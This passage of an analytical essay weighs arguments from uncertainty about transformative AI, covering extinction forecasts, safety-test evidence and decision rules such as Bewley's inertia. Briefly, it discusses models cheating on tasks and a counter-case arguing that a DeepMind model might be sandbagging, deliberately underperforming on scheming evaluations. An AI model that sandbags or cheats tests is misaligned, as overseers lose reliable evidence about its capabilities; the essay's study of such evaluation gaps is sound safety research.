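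However, it would show only that F is better than G at long shots like those in the contest. It would not vindicate extinction forecasts, because Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that extinction by AI is not that kind of long shot. Their argument therefore depends mostly on their point about reference classes, and they themselves call the lack of a reference class "a matter of degree, not kind".

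They also give reasons to think that the published numbers are too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They also say that unsure forecasters will lean towards the top of their range, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens. This last reason is weaker than it looks because, as they acknowledge in a note, the score rewards reporting the average of one's range. A forecaster who thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0.01 or 2 per cent should report about 1 per cent, which is also the figure an expected-value calculation requires. They mention reasons for underestimation too, but set these aside because, they argue, it is the people who want restrictions who have to justify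 their estimates.

### Replies in defence of probabilities

Forecasters reply that people who avoid numbers are still making judgements. Someone who calls a danger "negligible" has made a forecast, but listeners have to guess what probability they mean. 23 NATO officers gave widely different answers when asked what various expressions of probability meant to them. Numbers can mislead too, but they can also reveal differences in meaning that might otherwise go unnoticed. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times the figure they would associate with that label, which implies a figure of about 0.015 per cent.

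The defenders also point to events with no clear reference class that forecasters handled well. In December 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Its community estimated the probability at 34 per cent on 15 December, 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February, when some commentators were still writing that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is one success, and wars are far more common than the arrival of superintelligence, so it shows only that forecasters can do useful work somewhat beyond the kinds of events insurers cover.

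Forecasters who disagree about extinction can still test part of their disagreement if they also disagree about what will happen first. Suppose Anna puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.1 per cent and Ben puts it at 10 per cent. Anna gives a 1 per cent chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down a national power grid for a day within five years, and Ben gives it 80 per cent. If the attack happens, it favours Ben's view over Anna's by 80 to 1. If it doesn't, that favours Anna's view by about 5 to 1. Neither result would establish the probability of extinction, because Ben could be right about power grids and wrong about what he thinks follows. But we would learn something about whose understanding of AI to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this argument. They regard forecasts of AI milestones as meaningful, and a good record on milestones as evidence of skill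 at forecasting further ones.

### What the forecasting tournament found

The largest attempt to apply these methods to extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It brought together specialists, including AI experts, with *superforecasters*, who have outstanding records of predicting events such as elections and wars. Over several months, participants made forecasts, gave written reasons and tried to change one another's minds, and those who succeeded were paid. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts about 2100, and no one could collect a reward after extinction, so they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. In earlier work on the effects of Covid-19 policies, reciprocal scoring had produced forecasts as good as those from the usual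 methods.

Narayanan and Kapoor report these figures for extinction caused by AI by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate is about eight times the superforecasters'. A fairly worried expert's estimate is at least a hundred times a fairly relaxed superforecaster's, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. The organisers wrote that few people changed their minds, and in a follow-up study they traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written reasons for the forecasts and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligence, and no quantitative models.

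The tournament supports their claim that nobody knows the probability. Whether that matters for policy depends on how much the measure under discussion costs. In the toy calculation earlier in this report, a measure that halved the danger and cost a hundredth of the possible loss was worthwhile if the probability of that loss was above 2 per cent, a threshold between the two medians. If the measure cost a ten-thousandth of the loss, the threshold would drop to 0.02 per cent, and both medians would be far above it.

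A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that an estimate of the danger from asteroids can leave out human action, because the asteroid comes whether we act or not, but an estimate of the danger from AI can't, because AI exists only if people build it. A forecast of 3 per cent therefore includes the forecaster's guesses about what companies and governments will do. A low figure may partly reflect an expectation that people will take precautions, so it is not the probability of disaster if nobody takes them.

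The tournament also asked about nearer developments, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The superforecasters had expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts in 2030. It happened in July 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who uses the extinction figures at all to prefer the superforecasters', since trained forecasters usually do better than experts. On the Olympiad question, however, the experts' forecast was closer.

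Recent forecasting errors have underestimated the speed of AI progress, which counts against the argument that AI forecasters always raise false alarms. Older forecasts did expect too much too soon. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist by the end of the century, and Vinge records a complaint that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for thirty years. Underestimating the speed of progress doesn't necessarily mean underestimating the danger, because faster progress might also bring better safety methods.

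More recent work supports the same conclusion. In a 2026 review that language models drafted and human researchers directed and checked, Sarma and colleagues compare expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, and find that all of them have moved towards earlier dates. Between surveys a year apart, the experts' median date moved 13 years earlier for machines that outperform people at every task, and 48 years earlier for the full automation of labour. If forecasters were using their evidence well, their next revision should be as likely to move the date later as earlier. Repeated revisions towards earlier dates suggest that they had been too slow to adjust, although the methods are not wholly independent, since the same news affects them all.

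That doesn't prove skill. Sarma and colleagues say the field lacks resolved forecasts to judge forecasters by, and that the wording of a question can shift an estimate by ten to fifteen years. They still think some of the inputs are informative. Computing power follows from the economics of hardware, investment reflects the judgment of people who could lose money, and AI models have improved fairly regularly as developers used more computing and data.

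### How much we know about which questions

It is better to ask separately about what AI systems will soon be able to do, how today's systems fail, and what society will look like in the long run. People who assume that nobody can know how AI will turn out treat these as one question.

We know most about how today's systems fail, because we can test them. A tester can run a model on the same task a thousand times and count how often it invents a fact, ignores an instruction or cheats. Insurers use frequencies of this kind, and collecting them requires no theory of superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues name several bodies that do some of this work, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit METR. They also warn that leading tests often become too easy within two years, and that test questions leak into the data on which developers train their models, so a good score may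 mean less than it appears to. We don't yet know whether a failure in a present system will disappear, persist or get worse in a much more capable one. Even so, anyone who says that nobody knows whether AI systems will do what people intend is leaving out a good deal of evidence about when current systems fail to.

We know a fair amount about near-term AI capabilities, though recent forecasts have been too low. We know less about what test results imply for real-world effects. In 2024 a combined forecast from more than 1,300 people on Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but were unimpressed, because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and exam results do not even show whether AI can replace a worker. They would prefer forecasts of effects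 on jobs or military spending, which matter more but are harder to settle. Sarma and colleagues suggest signs that planners could watch for instead of dates, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks without help, or automating more than half of AI research.

The arguments from Vinge and Popper do hold for long-run social outcomes. Nobody can say who will hold power after a transformation by AI, what people will do all day, or what they will think worth doing. Human extinction depends partly on capabilities and failures that testers can study, and partly on how institutions respond over decades, where Popper's doubts apply in full. This may be why estimates of its likelihood vary so widely, and why more evidence about today's models has not narrowed the range.

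The premise that we cannot know about transformative AI is true of some questions and false of others, and the argument from unknowability works only if it is true of the questions that bear on the decision. A duty to report accidents takes less guesswork than a twenty-year ban, because the duty depends mainly on how present systems fail, while the ban depends much more on the long run, about which much really is unknown.

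### Applying the ignorance evenly

Suppose someone insists that we know nothing relevant about transformative AI, so that any probability of disaster from 0 to 100 per cent is as good as any other. They then cannot say that things will probably be fine, because that means the probability of disaster is low. Nor can they say that restrictions on AI would backfire, since that is a prediction about how a policy will affect a future they say nobody can predict.

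Narayanan and Kapoor face a version of this problem. They want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the danger is negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (the danger of extinction). Another reader asks in a comment how they can be confident of that if forecasts in this area are so unreliable, and whether good policies should also have to help if the danger is high.

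They can fairly answer that we can know something raises or lowers a danger without knowing how large the danger is. A doctor can be sure that smoking raises a patient's risk of lung cancer without knowing how high that risk is. Similarly, evidence about how companies behave under restrictions, or about who benefits when AI models are open to everyone, might show that a ban would do harm, even if nobody can put a number on the risk of extinction.

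However, anyone can give this answer. If we can know that a ban would raise the danger without knowing how large the danger is, we may also be able to know that independent audits, better security or a period of testing before release would lower it. Both sides then have to produce evidence about particular measures, and neither can dismiss the other's evidence by saying that the future is unknowable. A person can avoid this requirement only by denying that we can know even whether any measure would raise or lower the danger, and that person has no grounds for recommending that AI development go ahead.

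## Checking the step from not knowing to expecting no harm

People who say that nobody can know how AI will turn out often assume that it will turn out well. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, calls this step the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. He thinks people made the same mistake about timing for years. They had no idea when powerful AI would arrive, so they assumed it was decades away, and then AI advanced faster than most of them expected.

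The step is invalid by itself, because not knowing what will happen is as compatible with disaster as with success. But someone who takes it may be relying on an unstated premise. Alexander considers and rejects three: that things which kill humanity are very rare, that disaster is only one of many possible outcomes, and that an unproven danger counts as zero. He is right that none of them justifies expecting no harm, but he dismisses the first too quickly, and his own alternative has a serious problem.

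### Rare disasters and reference classes

Nothing has ever killed off humanity, so it seems reasonable to start from a very low probability of extinction and to raise it only given strong arguments. If the future of AI is as uncertain as people say, nobody has such arguments, and the probability stays very low.

Alexander replies that we have no record of what happens when people build something more intelligent than themselves, and that anyone who looks for a similar record can find one that supports their view. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none killed everyone, which suggests a probability of human extinction near zero. But about a dozen times, he says, a more intelligent species has succeeded its ancestor, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*, and each time the older species was wiped out, which suggests a probability near 100 per cent.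 Users of the forum LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis".

Both records are poor evidence. A species can disappear by evolving into its successor, without being killed off. And if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, so every society that looks back will find a clean record. Even taken at face value, a hundred safe inventions do not reduce the probability of a fatal one to zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule that after N successes in a row, the probability of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2). After a hundred safe inventions, that is 101/102, which leaves a chance of about 1 per cent that the next one kills everyone. After a dozen replaced species, the rule gives a probability of 13/14, or about 93 per cent, that the next one is replaced too. One formula probably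 does not suit every subject, but this one shows that a short clean record is weak evidence of safety.

Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the difficulty of choosing a comparison affects most interpretations of probability, not only those that define probability as a frequency. The arrival of transformative AI is an individual case, and *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* finds that statistical tools cannot solve the problem for such cases, though they can reduce it for people who make many predictions at once.

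Still, the argument from rarity has some merit, and Alexander later came close to granting it. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he writes that knowing most technologies don't destroy the world should give us a low starting probability that AI will. He adds that we can't simply treat AI as a typical technology, because it is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts. This seems right, since evidence about AI in particular can move the probability up or down from that starting point. But anyone who argues from rarity is relying on what they know about technology, so they can no longer say that the outcome is completely uncertain.

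### Counting the possible outcomes

Alexander next considers an argument based on his reading of Cowen's remark that every future is a "distant possibility". According to this argument, if a hundred things could happen and human extinction is one of them, its probability is 1 per cent.

He responds by returning to his example of the alien starship. The aliens might want to share their technology, study us, buy uranium or convert us to their religion, and by imagining more motives one can make the chance that they kill us seem as small as one likes. This treats outcomes as equally likely even though some are much more specific than others. "The aliens want to study us" covers far more possibilities than a visit from aliens whose religion requires them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years.

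The same trick works in the other direction, as equal shares for the same future show:

| How we list the outcomes | Number of outcomes | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, or survival | 2 | 50% |
| Extinction, or one of nine kinds of survival | 10 | 10% |
| Extinction, or one of 99 kinds of survival | 100 | 1% |
| Survival, or one of 99 kinds of extinction | 100 | 99% |

Nothing about the world changes from row to row.

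The top row is also Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty, and it too depends on how we divide the possibilities. Norton (2006), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, repeats an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which. If we give all three the same probability, France gets one third. If we list the options as France and the British Isles, France gets one half. Always comparing a statement with its denial, as Alexander might suggest, doesn't solve the problem, because "he is French", "he is Irish" and "he is British" would each get 50 per cent, adding up to 150 per cent when the total should be 100.

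Norton argues that we can't, in general, pick out one natural list of possibilities and ignore the others. He illustrates this with a glass of wine and water. We know only that the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2. If we spread our belief evenly over that ratio, the chance that the glass holds more water than wine is two thirds. If we spread it evenly over the ratio of wine to water, which also lies between 1/2 and 2, the chance is one third. The two descriptions are symmetric, so neither is more natural than the other. Norton concludes that a probability distribution can't represent complete ignorance, and that people can assign equal probabilities only when they already know enough to choose the right list.

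Sometimes people do know enough to divide the possibilities evenly. If a prize is behind one of three doors, one third is a sensible probability for each, and few would worry about other ways of dividing up the doors. According to *Culture War Roundup for the week of January 15, 2024* (2024), a discussion thread on the forum The Motte, Alexander has tried to limit his rule similarly, by applying it only to elementary statements, not compound ones. A participant asked how anyone could tell that "bloxors are greeblic" is elementary without understanding the words.

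The same participant pointed out that neutral beliefs about individual things can imply a very confident belief about the group. If each of 100 bloxors independently has a 50 per cent chance of being greeblic, the chance that 70 or more are greeblic is about 0.004 per cent. Someone who doesn't know what a bloxor is would then be almost certain that fewer than 70 are greeblic. Another participant replied that we can treat the share of greeblic bloxors as unknown too. If every share is equally likely, the chance of 70 or more rises to about 31 per cent, although each bloxor still has a 50 per cent chance. The 50 per cent figure therefore leaves out much of what a person believes. Alexander partly accepts this in his later post, where he says that 50 per cent describes the balance between outcomes and not how much anyone knows about them.

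For someone who knows nothing, the best answer is probably a range from 0 to 100 per cent, or no probability at all, which is the view the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to critics of equal shares. Neither answer supports alarm or calm. Alexander doesn't apply his own rule to AI. He says that people object to 50 per cent because they know quite a lot about technology, and he put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 33 per cent in 2023 and 20 per cent in the later post.

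### When finding nothing is evidence

Alexander's last candidate is that we should treat a danger as zero until someone proves it. He compares this to the start of the coronavirus pandemic. As he tells it, doctors found that nobody had studied whether the new virus could spread between people and announced that there was no evidence it could, though there was also no evidence that it couldn't. He accepts "no evidence" as a reason to doubt that a given drug cures cancer, but only because most things don't cure cancer.

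This argument is stronger when someone has looked for the danger and failed to find it. How much that failure should lower our estimate of the danger depends on how likely the search was to find the danger if it was there. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous, so that each has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous before we test it, and that the test never gives a false alarm.

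Suppose 200 of 1,000 systems are dangerous. A test that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous systems will flag 180 and miss 20. The 800 safe systems also pass, so a system that passes has a 20/820 chance of being dangerous, or about 2.4 per cent. A test that catches only 10 per cent will miss 180, which raises the chance to 180/980, or about 18 per cent. In general, if p is the probability of danger before the test and d is the share of real dangers that the test catches, the probability after a clean result is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). When nobody has looked, as was the case with the coronavirus, d is zero and the probability stays at p.

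So "we tested it and found nothing" is a real argument, and we need to ask about d, which is hard to estimate for AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists ways a test can miss something: it may leave out the relevant ability, cover too narrow a range of conditions, or examine parts separately when the dangerous behaviour comes from their combination. Some problems may appear only in use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of systems that rely on outdated information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. It also notes that some developers looked for harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models and could not rule them out, which is less reassuring than finding nothing.

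Running more tests helps only if they miss different dangers. Two independent tests that each catch 90 per cent of dangers would together miss 1 per cent, and a system that passed both would have about a 0.25 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the second test misses everything the first one missed, the chance stays at 2.4 per cent.

Reviewers raised this problem about Google DeepMind's safety argument that a model lacks the abilities needed for scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents a counter-case, a deliberate attempt to argue the other side. According to the counter-case, the tests of stealth are less independent than their number suggests, and the company has not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging, meaning deliberately doing badly. Sandbagging is worse than an ordinary gap in a test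 because the systems most able to do it may also be the ones testers most need to catch. The counter-case gives us a reason to use a lower value of d, though it doesn't establish that the model is dangerous.

The absence of any AI catastrophe so far is similar to a search that found nothing. It is good evidence that systems like today's don't easily cause catastrophes, but much weaker evidence about far more capable systems, because even if those would be disastrous, we would not have seen the disaster yet.

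### When the argument for safety may be wrong

Sometimes people don't rely on ignorance at all and offer a calculation that the danger is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the argument's being sound, the probability we want is:

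P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, and we think there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

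One in a thousand is a modest estimate of how often experts make mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite research on medical journals which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano has spoken of disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A calculation might well produce such a number, but nobody can be that sure the calculation is correct.

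Ord and colleagues describe a flaw in a real safety argument. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists worried that it might produce "strangelets", clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth. An influential analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year, relying partly on the fact that similar natural collisions have not destroyed the stars and planets we can see. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that we could only be living on a planet that had survived, however common such disasters were. The record of harmless inventions has the same weakness. They corrected for this and got a lower figure, below one in a trillion per year. So a flaw in an argument for safety does not necessarily mean there is any danger.

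The weakest part of the method is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. When an argument for safety fails, we go back to what we would have believed without it, and people can reasonably disagree about what that is. In the example above, if that fallback probability were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the chance of a flaw would make no difference to the total. Ord and colleagues admit that this term is the hardest to estimate. They also use it to explain why their argument doesn't forbid everything, including dropping a pencil. Nobody can describe how dropping a pencil would destroy the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. With AI, people have described several ways a disaster could happen, so a fallback probability of almost zero would need a defence.

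Allowing for a flaw in an argument raises an estimate that is close to zero, because nearly every alternative is higher. For middling estimates, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true probability is lower, but the correction is small. Few published estimates of extinction by AI are near one in a billion, so the correction matters most for people who claim certainty, such as Huang with his "0% chance" of AI ending the world by 2030. If there is a 5 per cent chance that his reasoning is flawed, and a 2 per cent chance of disaster if it is, the probability becomes 0.1 per cent. The same correction lowers estimates close to 100 per cent. If an argument puts extinction at 99 per cent but has a 30 per cent chance of being flawed, and the danger would then be 10 per cent, the total falls to about 72 per cent.

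A second argument helps if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. For example, physicists defending the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black holes it made would quickly evaporate. They also argued that if the black holes didn't evaporate, either they would consume the Earth too slowly to matter or similar ones would already have destroyed certain stars that we can still see. AI developers are now writing *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, but have less to base them on. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that engineers traditionally list every hazard before a system goes into operation, which is infeasible for AI because people discover new capabilities and dangers only through realistic testing. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) offers developers a checklist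 that includes whether they have looked for evidence against their own claim, which someone who starts by assuming there will be no harm is unlikely to have done.

### How wider uncertainty changes the expected loss

Uncertainty about how severe a danger will be can also raise the expected harm, even if the average severity stays the same. This happens when harm grows faster than severity. If a cyberattack closes one hospital, other hospitals can take its patients. An attack that closes ten at once leaves the patients nowhere to go, so it does more than ten times the harm.

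Suppose damage equals severity squared. An event certain to have a severity of 5 causes damage of 25. If the severity is instead equally likely to be 0 or 10, the average is still 5, but the expected damage is half of 0 plus half of 100, or 50. This uncertainty doubles the expected damage. With damage of this form, the expected damage is always the square of the average severity plus the variance, a measure of how widely the possible severities spread. Someone who says "it could be nothing, or it could be terrible" has therefore given more reason for concern than someone who is confident of a moderate problem.

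The same arithmetic applies to benefits. If the value of AI grows with the square of its success, perhaps because each discovery makes others possible, then a guaranteed success of 5 is worth 25, while an even chance of 0 or 10 is worth 50 on average. An enthusiast can therefore argue that uncertainty about the outcome is a reason to go ahead.

The effect reverses when harms or benefits level off. If value equals the square root of success, a certain 5 is worth about 2.2 and the even chance of 0 or 10 only about 1.6. Many benefits level off this way, since a second cure for the same disease is worth less than the first. Harm levels off too, at extinction, because nothing worse can happen to a species. So wide uncertainty isn't a reason for caution or for boldness until someone says how the harms and benefits grow, and people who claim to know nothing about the outcome can't say that.

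### Disaster is easier to describe

None of Alexander's candidates includes Cowen's point that people who argue about the future grow too gloomy, because disaster is easier to describe than success. This bias justifies discounting their estimates somewhat, by an amount that depends on its strength. Suppose someone puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, and the bias has made those odds four times too high. The corrected odds are 1 to 16, or about 6 per cent. To bring 20 per cent down to 0.1 per cent, the bias would have to inflate the odds about 250 times, and Cowen gives no reason to think it is that strong. The 2022 forecasting tournament is a small test of his claim, since months of argument there changed few minds. But many participants had probably heard the arguments before, so the test doesn't rule out a slower drift towards gloom.

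The bias probably exaggerates dangers that are easy to picture, such as an explosion or a robot army. Dangers that are hard to picture may get too little attention, as damage to the ozone layer did when engineers were choosing refrigerants. Some benefits, such as a cure for cancer, are also easy to describe, and companies have a financial interest in promoting them.

Cowen's point is strongest against long chains of reasoning about systems that nobody has built, where each step seems plausible but no outside evidence can correct a mistake. It has little bearing on a finding that a model cheated on a given share of its tasks, because the testers observed and counted those cases.

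## Deciding what counts as doing nothing

A government and an AI company could both argue that nobody knows what will happen, so it is best to do nothing. The government would then let companies keep developing AI, while the company would train no new models. Any such argument therefore needs a *baseline*, the course of events that counts as doing nothing and against which we compare action.

### Bewley's inertia rule

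The most rigorous version of "when you cannot tell, stay put" comes from *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), by the economist Truman Bewley. Bewley wanted to make precise the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Standard theory assumes that a person can rank any two options or is indifferent between them, which economists call *completeness*. Bewley dropped this assumption and added *inertia*, the assumption that a person gives up the status quo only for an alternative they prefer to it.

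Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, give the formal rule for ranking options. Let Π be the range of probabilities, π any member of it, and E_π[u(a)] the expected value of option a if π is correct. Then a is at least as good as b if and only if

E_π[u(a)] ≥ E_π[u(b)] for every π in Π.

We can rank one option above another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range. If the range contains only one probability, this is the ordinary expected value rule.

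Suppose that building an AI system yields 10 minus 100 times the probability of harm, that not building it yields 0, and that the probability lies between 1 and 40 per cent. The value of building then lies anywhere from 9 to −30. Building is better if the probability is below 10 per cent and worse if it is above, so we cannot rank the two options. This differs from indifference, because someone who was indifferent would choose to build if doing so became even slightly more valuable. Here, adding 1 to the value of building only shifts the range to between 10 and −29, and we still cannot rank the options.

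Under inertia, changing the baseline reverses the advice, even though the numbers and the ignorance stay the same. We depart from the baseline only if the alternative is better at every probability, and neither stopping nor building is. So we continue if the baseline is continued development, and we do not build if the baseline is a world without the system.

The rule does allow some changes. Suppose safeguards reduce the benefit by 0.4 and halve the probability of harm. Building with them then yields 9.6 − 50p, where p is the probability of harm without safeguards.

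| Option | Value if p is 1% | Value if p is 10% | Value if p is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 9 | 0 | −30 |
| Build with safeguards | 9.1 | 4.6 | −10.4 |
| Do not build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Building with safeguards is better than building without them at every probability in the range. So even someone who treats continued development as the baseline, and follows Bewley strictly, should adopt the safeguards. Someone whose baseline is a world without the system should still not build it, because even the safeguarded version could turn out far worse than not building.

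### Choosing the baseline

A person who cannot rank the options could still toss a coin, ask someone else, or use a rule that needs no baseline, such as maximin or minimax regret, which the next section covers. Inertia therefore needs a separate defence, and the version of Bewley's paper published in 2002, *Knightian decision theory. I*, treats providing one as a central problem.

One possible defence of keeping a default is that people may worry less about making a mistake if they stay with an option they know, as Ortoleva (2008) suggests in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*. Another is that a default can carry information. Gilboa and Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, give the example of an employee who does not know how much to pay into a pension. If a well-meaning administrator set the default to suit most people, keeping it may be wise, though copying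 others can also lead everyone into the same mistake.

Neither defence gives much support to treating continued AI development as the baseline. We are familiar with today's systems, but the point of continuing is to build unfamiliar ones. The present pace of development came about through competition between companies, not because anyone chose it to suit most people. A defender could answer that competition also reveals information, such as what customers want, but it reveals much less about harm to people who are not customers.

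The baseline for doing nothing can also change over time. Before a company releases an AI system, uncertainty about its effects can be a reason to hold it back. Once customers depend on the system, the company can cite uncertainty about the effects of withdrawing it as a reason to keep it available. If keeping the current situation always counts as doing nothing, whoever acts first can use uncertainty to argue against reversing the action. Choosing a baseline is therefore close to deciding who bears the burden of proof, which a later section discusses.

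### Cowen's reply that there is no stasis

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, Cowen answers the plane objection by saying that no "ongoing stasis" is available. The old stability consisted of American dominance and slow technological change. Cowen thinks American dominance is under strain, and that much depends on Ukraine and Taiwan. He expects technological stability to end mainly because of AI, though he says biomedicine might end it too. But whether to slow AI down is the question under debate, so he can treat AI's arrival as part of the background only by assuming that nobody can delay it. That assumption is reasonable for a single company and perhaps for a single country. It is less obvious for all of them together, so his argument depends heavily on his view that international cooperation is not a realistic option.

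He is right that doing nothing carries risks of its own. In the example, not building was worth 0. Suppose instead that without the system we would fail to deal with some other danger, which makes not building worth −5. Building is now better by 15 − 100p, so the break-even probability rises from 10 to 15 per cent. That is still inside the range, so we still cannot rank the options. Building would be better across the whole range only if not building were worth less than −30.

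Cowen's reply is stronger if rivals will build the same system anyway. Not building would then be worth −100p, because we would face the danger without the benefits. Building is better by 10 at every probability, so the choice of baseline no longer matters. But this assumes that our restraint would remove none of the danger. If it would remove a share s, building is better by 10 − 100ps. If s is less than a quarter, that is above zero even at the top of the range, where p is 40 per cent, so we should build. If s is more than a quarter, we again cannot rank the options. To use this version of the reply, Cowen needs an estimate of how rivals would respond to our restraint.

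It also does not follow that all ways of going ahead are equally good. A traveller whose terminal is on fire may have to board some plane, but can still choose the one with enough fuel. Building with safeguards was better than building without them at every probability in the table. But if much of the danger comes from rivals, one company's safeguards will remove less of it than the table assumes, and measures that bind all the companies will matter more.

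### Why ignorance makes people stay put

People often show inertia, whether or not it is reasonable. *Ambiguity Seeking as a Result of the Status Quo Bias*, by Roca, Hogarth and Maule, reports an experiment in which 180 students imagined they could win £10 by guessing the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. One urn held 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other held 100 in unknown proportions. Of the 72 students who chose between the urns, 28 (39 per cent) took the unknown one. The other students first received a ticket for the unknown urn and could then swap it for the known one. In one group, 24 of 41 (59 per cent) kept their ticket. In another group, who had picked their colour before hearing about the swap, 50 of 67 (75 per cent) kept theirs.

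Roca and colleagues repeated the test with real money and slightly different urns. Students without a ticket chose the unknown urn 43 per cent of the time. When students had picked a ticket for that urn from a set of three, 71 per cent kept the ticket. When the experimenter handed out the tickets, 52 per cent kept theirs, but the difference between 52 and 43 per cent could be due to chance.

The students lost nothing by keeping the ticket in the £10 game, because a player who can pick either colour has no reason to expect worse odds from the unknown urn. But the cases differed in which ticket the students already had, and ignorance of the urn's contents cannot be a reason both to avoid that urn and to keep a ticket for it.

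On Bewley's theory, inertia should appear whenever people don't know the odds. Maltz and Romagnoli (2015), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, tested this with 143 students in New York, who chose between gambles with and without owning one of them first. Owning a gamble with known odds made students 12 percentage points more likely to choose it over one with unknown odds, and owning a gamble with unknown odds made them 10 points more likely to choose it over one with known odds. Ownership had no significant effect when both gambles had known odds or when both had unknown odds.

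The last result is a problem for the theory, since inertia ought to be strongest when people are totally ignorant. That case is also the most like AI, if we don't know the odds for either going on or stopping. Maltz and Romagnoli suggest that people stick with what they have when the options are dissimilar. The result doesn't support the idea that people who know nothing about either option naturally stay where they are, though a choice between chips in a bag is very different from a choice about AI.

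Other experiments tested whether people are unable to rank options. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) offered participants 21 choices between an unknown urn and a known one whose contents changed by five balls from one choice to the next. Participants could also leave a choice to a fair random device. Someone with a single probability in mind should do this at most once, when the two urns seem equally good. Of the 35 people in the main analysis, which excluded 20 others for making plainly inferior choices, 48 per cent did it more than once. Only about 10 per cent did so in a version where a sure €7.50 replaced the unknown urn.

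More recently, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, asked people to bet on which of two shapes was larger. Many choices fitted ordinary expected value. Many others didn't fit any plausible complete ranking, but an adapted form of Bewley's model could account for them. Both experiments support Bewley's claim that people sometimes cannot rank options. But neither gave people a status quo to keep, and many who could not choose were content to leave the choice to chance.

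People also sometimes avoid choosing for reasons other than ignorance of the probabilities. Nielsen and Rigotti let more than 1,300 people decline to rank bets, most of which were on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. In the main sample, 39 per cent declined at least once, though in only about 3 per cent of comparisons. People who were unsure of the probability declined only slightly more often than people who were sure (43 against 36 per cent). Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the main difficulty was deciding how much risk to accept, and more information about probabilities would not help with that. Sautua (2016), in *Does Uncertainty Cause Inertia in Decision Making?*, found considerable inertia and attributed it equally to indecision and to fear of regretting a switch.

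### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Groups have another reason not to act. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each group member. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost about €15. Players announced non-binding pledges before buying chips.

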